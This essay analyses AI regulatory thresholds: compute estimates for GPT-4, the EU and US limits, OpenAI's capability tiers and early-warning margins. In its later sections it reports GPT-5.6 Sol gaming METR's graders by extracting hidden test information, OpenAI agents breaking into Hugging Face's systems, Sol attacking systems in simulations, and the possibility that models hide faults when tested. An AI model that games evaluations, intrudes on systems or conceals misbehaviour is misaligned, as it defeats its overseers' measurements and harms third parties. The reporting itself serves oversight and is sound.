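Since 2023, governments have set thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, or FLOP, used to train an AI model. Companies that exceed a threshold take on extra duties. An American executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and EU negotiators settled on 10^25 that December. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known model at the time. Outside estimates put it between the two thresholds but were so uncertain that the true figure could have been below the European threshold or level with the American one.

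### Why laws count operations

Regulators mainly care about what a model can do, but testing that takes expert work and is possible only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better, and this tends to bring broader abilities, including dangerous ones. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

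Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies. In March 2024, Clark calculated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that reaching 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $7 million, and 10^26 about $69 million. Allowing for failed runs raised these figures to about $10 million and $104 million.

Heim and Koessler would use training compute to select models for closer scrutiny, including tests of dangerous ability, but not to determine on its own which safeguards a model needs. Compute is a crude guide to risk, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. Improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning, one of the most common, usually adds only about 1% to the training compute total.

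Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that building a new model from an existing one can save up to about 90% of the training compute. A developer could then use about 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, to get a model that would otherwise have needed 10^26, the American threshold. Developers can also let a model use more compute each time someone runs it, which neither threshold counts. Like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s, training compute is easy to calculate but only loosely related to what regulators want to know.

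### Estimating a figure the developer keeps secret

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × length of the run × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run actually achieves. The second method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

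Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

The second formula is accurate when a developer publishes the inputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and gets 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

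OpenAI published none of the figures needed to calculate GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders had to rely on leaks and unofficial reports. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 report that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. They also say that training runs for large models typically last two to four months, with utilisation of 20% to 60%. The next table combines these figures.

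| Length of run | FLOP at 20% utilisation | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Three months | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Four months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 |

Only the shortest and least efficient run falls below 10^25. If the chip count is right, training compute could not have reached 10^26, because even a four-month run at 60% utilisation would have needed more than 50,000 A100s to do so. But every entry in the table depends on that one count. A leaked parameter count would allow a second estimate, but the two might not be independent, because both leaks could come from the same person.

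Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction, so the range for GPT-4 is 4 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

### Two choices made in 2023

| | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compared with Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | five times as high | half as high |
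| Cost of reaching it, according to Clark | about $104 million | about $10 million |
| Known models above it at the end of 2024 | none | about 20 |
| Main duties | notify the government, share safety test results, report on the model's security | notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |

The American order told the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report, and set 10^26 as a temporary threshold until it did. Because that was above the training compute of every known model, companies did not have to report anything already on sale, but the government would hear about the next generation while companies were still planning it. An error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute did little harm to that aim. If the true figure was at the top of Epoch AI's range, the next generation would have crossed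 the threshold sooner.

The European number depended much more on GPT-4. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time. In questions and answers about the new law, the European Commission named GPT-4 as a model above the threshold and said Google's Gemini was probably another. OpenAI had published nothing to support the claim about GPT-4, though it may have told officials more in private. Gemini may have been the safer example, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists its largest version at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.

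The Commission had perhaps a one-in-four chance of being wrong about GPT-4. This assumes that Epoch AI's range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low. On the same assumptions, GPT-4 had about a one-in-20 chance of exceeding 10^26. The reported chip count makes both possibilities less likely. The negotiators would have needed a threshold of 4 × 10^24 to be 95% sure of capturing GPT-4 without relying on that count, and this would also have captured weaker models.

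A mistake would have done the EU little harm. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so GPT-4's exact position relative to the threshold has not yet had much legal importance. The 10^25 threshold has mattered far more for later models.

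The EU attached the heavier duties to the lower threshold. A low threshold helps the regulator miss fewer dangerous models, and it is easy to justify if companies that cross it only have to fill in a form. It is harder to justify when they must also run evaluations and keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in use. The EU partly deals with this by letting companies argue that their models should be exempt.

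### When the developer has to report

A reporting duty removes most of the uncertainty about chips and parameters, because the developer knows both. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it.

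The developer may use any method, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The true value behind a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could therefore be between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25, so the Commission learns very little from the second significant figure. This margin is still small compared with outsiders' uncertainty.

| | Possible true figure when the estimate is 2 × 10^25 | Estimates that leave the side of the 10^25 threshold in doubt |
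|---|---|---|
| Developer's report, 30% error | 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.77 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Outside estimate, factor of 5 | 0.4 × 10^25 to 10 × 10^25 | 0.2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 |

The estimates that leave doubt about whether a model crosses the threshold span a factor of 25 for an outsider and less than 2 for a developer. The training compute of leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the outsider's range covers about two years of growth and the developer's about five months.

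A developer with an honest estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 may not subtract the 30% allowance to avoid notifying the Commission. But a developer who wants to avoid the duties can choose favourable assumptions about utilisation, and the Commission would struggle to prove bad faith over a small difference. The guidelines require only one estimate, although Erben and colleagues recommended making developers report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate so that officials could look for disagreements.

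The choice of what to count can affect a reported total more than measurement error does. The guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including samples it later discards. They exclude failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. A developer could therefore train a teacher with 10^26 FLOP for internal use, pass much of its ability to a smaller model, and correctly report less than 10^25 FLOP for the smaller one.

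Experts also disagree about how to count the compute of models made by combining other models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used for all ten, which would apparently give 10^26 FLOP. Better record-keeping would not reduce this tenfold difference.

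The Commission had better evidence for its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which it set as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. It calculated the training compute of eight models with roughly one billion parameters, mostly from published parameter and token counts, and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Even with known inputs, the figures for models of broadly similar size differed almost ninefold, because developers had trained them on very different amounts of data. No single number could have fitted all eight models, but anyone can check how the Commission chose 10^23.

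### The test behind the European number

The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. The Act's real test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, a level the Commission says will rise as models improve. The test is a pegged threshold because a developer's duties depend partly on what its competitors have achieved.

The compute threshold has stayed fixed while the leading models, which set the standard for the legal test, have improved. In 2023, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was probably among the leaders. Once the leaders use 50 or 100 times as much, a new model of that size is unlikely to match them, but the Act still presumes that it does. Its developer has to notify the Commission and provide the evidence against the presumption. The duties apply until the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument.

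Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer can argue either that its model does not match the most advanced ones or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Safeguards do not count as such a reason, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. A developer that makes the first argument before training is finished can submit forecasts of its model's test scores, which must show that the model will fall short of the most advanced ones.

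A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes applying the test more directly, by combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a simple measure of general capability and using it to identify the most advanced models. Regulators would not have to rely on compute, which is only weakly linked to ability, but they would have to wait for benchmark results and decide how close to the leader a model must be to count as matching it.

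A draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to combine the two approaches. It covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have kept the ability threshold constant as training became more efficient. But according to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024. Developers would therefore have had no known model to compare theirs with. The final bill went back to a plain count of operations, with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

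### Thresholds that follow the largest model

Another approach is to set the threshold at a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. Their main version covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model. In 2023 the largest was Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 would have been above it on nearly any estimate of its training compute in Epoch AI's range.

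Kumar and Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would capture. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median | 90% range |
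|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | all models released by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | all models released by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run | new models in each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The frontier-connected threshold captures fewer models, but the difference is smaller than the table suggests because the table's last row counts only one year's releases. Over four years the total would be about 60, compared with 81 for the fixed threshold of 10^26. The main advantage of the frontier-connected threshold is that the number of new models it captures stays roughly level from year to year, instead of rising as it does under a fixed threshold, so a regulator can plan its staffing.

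This stability comes partly from the forecasting method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep spending the same share of their compute on models of each size, measured relative to the largest model. If that holds, the number of models close to the largest hardly changes, however fast total compute grows. Their forecast would be much too low if many companies could suddenly afford to train models near the frontier, and too high if one company moved far ahead of the rest.

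A frontier-connected threshold would also make one company's secret compute figure important to all the others. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model, and outsiders estimate that compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate that could be off by a factor of 5. The threshold would be set at 5 × 10^25, but the correct value could be anywhere from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26. Mandatory reporting would narrow this range for the regulator, unless the largest model belonged to a company outside its jurisdiction. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall growth trend of leading models instead, which would reduce the effect of any single estimate.

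The greater weakness is that a model can fall outside the law without becoming any safer. If one developer trained a model ten times larger than any before it, the threshold would rise above most of its competitors' models that day. This makes sense if the law exists to warn governments about new abilities, since those will appear first in the newest models. But if the law exists to control models that could help someone carry out an attack, the threshold should fall over time, because more efficient training means a dangerous model takes less compute each year.

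### How the numbers have aged

President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, before any publicly known model had clearly crossed its threshold. The order's reporting duty may already have applied, though, to models that companies were planning or training in secret. By April, Kumar and Manning counted two models over the threshold. The Biden administration had also used 10^26 as a threshold in its last export rules for AI, which the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025.

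The threshold of 10^26 operations remains in state law, where California's frontier AI law of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act both use it to define the models they cover. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which is much easier to check than training compute.

The number of models above the EU's 10^25 threshold rose from about 20 at the end of 2024 to about 30 in April 2025. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more models than it expected. The growth seems to support him, though the negotiators never published the number they expected. Some of these models are not subject to the Act's duties because they are available only outside Europe, and others may not count as general-purpose.

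The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published a set of outside studies that October. In one of them, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They thought that regulators should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that 10^25 already covered older models unlikely to pose systemic risks. On the April count, though, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two models, so their recommendation relied on rapid growth to bring the number up to 10 to 20.

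They also forecast that between 25 and about 2,000 models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026, a range too wide for a regulator to plan its staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers were due to begin. That is roughly one person for each model in the April 2025 count, and about one for every five models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028.

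The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold, which was still in the official text as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The text requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", which leaves it largely free to choose when. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

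Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would fit the Act's own test better, provided the Commission was willing to designate dangerous models that fell below the new threshold. The test is about the leading models, and the current threshold makes the Commission use scarce staff time on models far behind them. There are still reasonable arguments for waiting. Training methods have improved, so a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP is probably more capable than GPT-4 was, and a higher threshold would release some models that are more dangerous than those the negotiators worried about in 2023. Developers also plan training runs months ahead and benefit from a stable rule.

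### Forecasting an estimate instead of a fact

Officials may use forecasts to estimate how many models will cross a threshold. A forecasting site might ask, for example, whether a company will release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year. Developers often keep the true figure secret, so the site may use Epoch AI's published estimate to settle the question. Forecasters are then predicting what Epoch AI will publish, which can differ from the amount of compute the company used.

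The difference is large near a threshold. Suppose a company employee knows that a new model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold of 10^26. If Epoch AI's estimates have the same error as in the GPT-4 calculation, there is about a 41% chance that Epoch will publish a figure above 10^26. The employee should therefore forecast 41%, despite knowing that the model is below the threshold. For a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold, the right forecast is only about 57%.

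An official could easily misread either forecast as doubt about the model, when the doubt is entirely about the estimate. The forecaster may also be allowing for delays in the data. Kumar and Manning left out 2024 because Epoch AI's database runs some months behind releases, so the answer at the end of December could still be "no" even if a model crossed the threshold in November. The database also lists only notable models, which excludes some that few people use or cite.

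These problems affect published counts too. Kumar and Manning built their forecast from Epoch AI's estimates, and Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data for theirs. If a later Epoch AI count matches either forecast, that forecast predicted the database well. The match would be weaker evidence about the true number of models, because an error in Epoch AI's estimates of secretive developers' compute could affect both the forecast and the count.

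Resolving a question on an estimate is still better than leaving the answer open to dispute, and Epoch AI has no models of its own to protect. The forecasting site can make clear what the probability refers to by asking whether Epoch AI will publish an estimate above 10^26 by a given date. A regulator who wants the probability that a model actually crossed the threshold needs a separate forecast of the true figure, even if nobody can score it until the developer discloses its records.

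## Capability thresholds when a model's ability is uncertain

Regulators can use training compute to select AI models for closer examination, but examiners then have to find out what each model can do. Some AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The hidden capability is the most that a determined attacker could do with the model, or that the model could do on its own. A developer can test its own model repeatedly, whereas the Admiralty could not inspect the German fleet of 1912 before it was built. Even so, tests may miss abilities that somebody later finds.

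Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare thresholds based on capability, compute and risk. A risk threshold directly states how much danger is acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours. But estimates of the risk from AI are still very unreliable. Capability is a better guide to risk than compute, and is easier to test than risk itself. Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds.

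OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits significant flaws automatically | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
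| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good engineer as an assistant | fully automates AI research |

A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Danger shown and danger not ruled out

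A developer can add safeguards once tests have shown that a model is dangerous, or as soon as tests fail to rule it out. The newsvendor rule helps to choose between these standards. Let *F* be the loss from needless safeguards and *M* the loss from a missed danger. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is 19 times *F*, the developer should act at 5%. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if *F* is 19 times *M*. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so adding safeguards as soon as tests fail to rule out danger is much easier to defend.

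The weakness of a "cannot rule out" standard is that it gives no probability. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any model. A risk threshold could supply one. As an invented example, suppose a company accepts a yearly chance of severe harm of one in 1,000, and believes that a High model without safeguards would create a chance of 20 in 1,000. It could then omit the safeguards only if the model had at most a 5% chance of being High. However, a company would have some incentive to produce a low risk estimate.

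OpenAI tries to find the upper limit of a model's ability by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work). It still treats the results as a lower bound, because users may find better methods later. But scores can also be too high, because a model with internet access may find the answers online, or a model may have seen a public test during training. Calling every score a lower bound is therefore cautious but not always accurate.

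### OpenAI's precautionary decisions

| Model | Date | Designation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | treated as High in biology | refused suspicious requests, sent potentially unsafe ones for expert review |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | treated as High in cybersecurity | monitored use, reserved advanced abilities for trusted users, sent risky requests to a weaker model |
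| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out | isolated test systems, monitored all use of Astra as an agent, paused internal work that fell short of the new controls |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | limited advanced cyber work to selected testers, extended monitoring to public use |

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks, as High while admitting that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed. On ten questions requiring a wide search of the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. On a test of correcting laboratory procedures, it beat earlier models but scored below the median of 19 scientists. Outside experts thought that it could greatly help people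 with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set semi-experienced users back by months.

Some of the tests may have understated what the agent could do. While SecureBio, an outside group, was testing it, the agent switched from long chains of actions to answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on part of the assessment fell below o3's.

OpenAI acted mainly because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together carry a model across it. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that compares each model only with the last may never see a large enough change to act on. But the same reasoning applies to every later model and gives no reason ever to remove the label. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including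 the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

The case for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was more systematic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyberattacks that caused severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. OpenAI chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. A model that failed any test was probably not High, but passing all three did not prove that it was, because the tests were easier than attacking a real, defended network.

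The newer model may have been only slightly more capable than GPT-5.2-Codex, which had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with security flaws. The older model succeeded in 87% of attempts and the newer one in 90%. OpenAI used 34 of the challenges and made three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. Any pass mark will separate some models that are nearly the same, so the change of label is weak evidence of a change in danger.

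The evidence on Astra became much stronger within a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had decided the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical. By 1 September it had more direct evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

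The most natural reading of OpenAI's framework required it to halt development, but it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. It separately paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, but attributes that pause to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the revision was still under way. A rule-out standard is supposed to trigger the safeguards before anybody has proof, which weakens OpenAI's possible defence that it had not yet designated Astra as Critical.

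### How large an early-warning margin should be

A model can become more dangerous between tests, and users can get more out of it after the last one. Developers can allow for this with an early-warning margin, which means acting when a test score reaches a level somewhat below the dangerous one. The margin needs to cover expected progress before the next test, gains from better prompting and tools, and the time it takes to prepare safeguards:

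warning level = dangerous level / (expected growth × gain from better prompting and tools)

A model's 50% time horizon, for example, is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a developer considers a horizon of 40 hours dangerous, expects horizons to double every four months, and tests every three months. Horizons then grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, between tests. If better prompting and tools could add another factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 2.5, and the warning level is 40 hours divided by 2.5, or about 16 hours.

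The warning level depends on the developer's schedule. If safeguards take two more months to prepare, it falls to about 11 hours. If the developer needs no preparation time but tests only every six months, it falls to about 9 hours. Frequent testing and ready safeguards therefore let a developer use a smaller margin without taking more risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian law, promises "appropriate safety margins" but does not specify their size. Its one example is OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it is. OpenAI does publish levels for some individual tests. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the warning level is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts, so roughly the third-best score determines it. OpenAI does not explain how a score of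 36.4% relates to helping a novice make a weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety margin the level includes.

Changing a test can also accidentally change the margin. When OpenAI replaced the easier tasks in its set of hacking challenges in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower. If OpenAI had kept the old pass mark, models would have needed considerably more ability to reach it.

OpenAI adds another allowance by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or partly withheld answers to 8.3% of the questions on one biology test, so counting those as successes could have raised its score by at most 8.3 percentage points. OpenAI publishes the rate, so a reader can subtract this allowance, which nobody could do with the Admiralty's worst-case assumptions.

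### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an independent group that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

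The next table compares METR's results with an invented threshold of 40 hours, about one working week. "Shown" means at least 97.5% likely to be above the threshold, and "ruled out" means at most 2.5% likely.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | Above 40 hours on the estimate alone? | Shown to be above? | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | no | no | yes, just |
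| left out | about 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | yes | no | no |
| as success | over 270 hours | – | yes | unclear without a range | no |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both models from the rival company Anthropic. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

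The right way to score an attempt in which a model cheats depends on what the evaluation is for. Counting a stolen answer as a success overstates the model's skill as a programmer, because the model has not shown that it could have done the work. Counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. If the evaluation is meant to test whether the model can break into computer systems, the cheating is some evidence that it can.

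A planner could weight each figure, as in the example of the three missile estimates. If cheating should be left out, Sol has roughly a 75% chance of being above 40 hours, assuming the lower half of METR's range follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If cheating should count as failure, the chance is about 2.5%. To get the overall chance below 5%, a developer would need to be about 97% sure that cheating should count as failure. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure, so a developer with a strict rule-out standard at 40 hours should have added the safeguards.

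METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not Critical in AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was a reasonable judgement, but a trend is least useful for detecting a sudden jump, which thresholds are partly meant to catch. The other scores came from OpenAI, which gained from a low estimate. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. OpenAI went further than METR and placed Sol below High.

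METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them. This possibility makes it harder to interpret Astra's result in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, where Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved, as OpenAI believes, but a model that recognized the test could have produced the same result.

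OpenAI later proposed a measure that does not depend on completing tasks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed limit. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

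### Forecasting the next risk tier

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to divide serious risks into tiers. Developers that sign the code must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This requirement gives regulators some of the warning they would otherwise have to get from a margin, and it keeps the forecast separate from the decision about safeguards.

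OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the code, sets out tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It contains no forecast dates, though the full version that regulators see may include them. In cybersecurity and biology, tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical in the *Preparedness Framework*, but the two frameworks define severe harm very differently. The governance framework's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the *Preparedness Framework*'s starts at thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model might need less ability to cause the smaller harm, so one set of thresholds may not suit both definitions.

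OpenAI has made looser forecasts in public. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted that its models would cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future", and the following February it began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It gave less notice about the next threshold, Critical. On 9 July 2026 it described its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, as below Critical, partly because Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. But 29 days later it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

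A forecast also needs to define what counts as passing a tier. For Astra, the precautionary date and the formal designation were 25 days apart. The gap is much longer in biology, where OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025 and still described its models as "treated as" High a year later. A forecast that a model would reach High in biology in 2025 would have been right if a precautionary designation counted, but not if the forecast required definitive evidence. Forecasts of training compute have a similar problem when they are judged against a published estimate.

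### Can precaution be used too often?

Precautionary safeguards can be expensive and can disrupt legitimate work. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI admits that they also hinder harmless users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. They may also delay people who are trying to repair security flaws, in which case the safeguards themselves reduce security.

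Frequent precaution can also make a label less informative. If a company calls every new model High, the label no longer distinguishes a proven danger from a possible one. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'", although his company said the same day that it lacked definitive evidence. Readers of his post could not have known from it that the label was a precaution.

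OpenAI argues that the alternative is worse. Boaz Barak, one of its researchers, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without strong safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, called the designation a significant step. Treating uncertain models as dangerous can do less harm overall even when most alarms are false. If each of five models has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and missing a danger does ten units of harm while adding needless safeguards does one, then treating all five as dangerous causes an average of four false alarms and four units of harm, while treating none as dangerous misses one danger on average and does ten.

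Early safeguards also give a company practice. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, so it did not have to start from scratch when Astra's results came in. This argument assumes that the safeguards work. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critical review of the 2025 release, called OpenAI's standard for High security vague and said outsiders would find it practically impossible to disprove a claim to have met it.

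The objection about meaning is easier to fix than the one about cost. A developer can publish its probability that a model has crossed the threshold next to the label, or use one label for a danger it has demonstrated and another for a danger it cannot rule out. OpenAI came close to the second with Astra, announcing the precaution in August and the finding in September. Doing the same in biology would show the public whether a year of newer models and further tests had made the original worry more or less likely to be right.

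## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors have

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors have. Anthropic promises to hold back a dangerous model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To apply these clauses, each company has to estimate how advanced its competitors are, how careful they are, or both. A company that is unsure what its own model can do can run more tests, but it can't test a competitor's unreleased model.

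### What the clauses require

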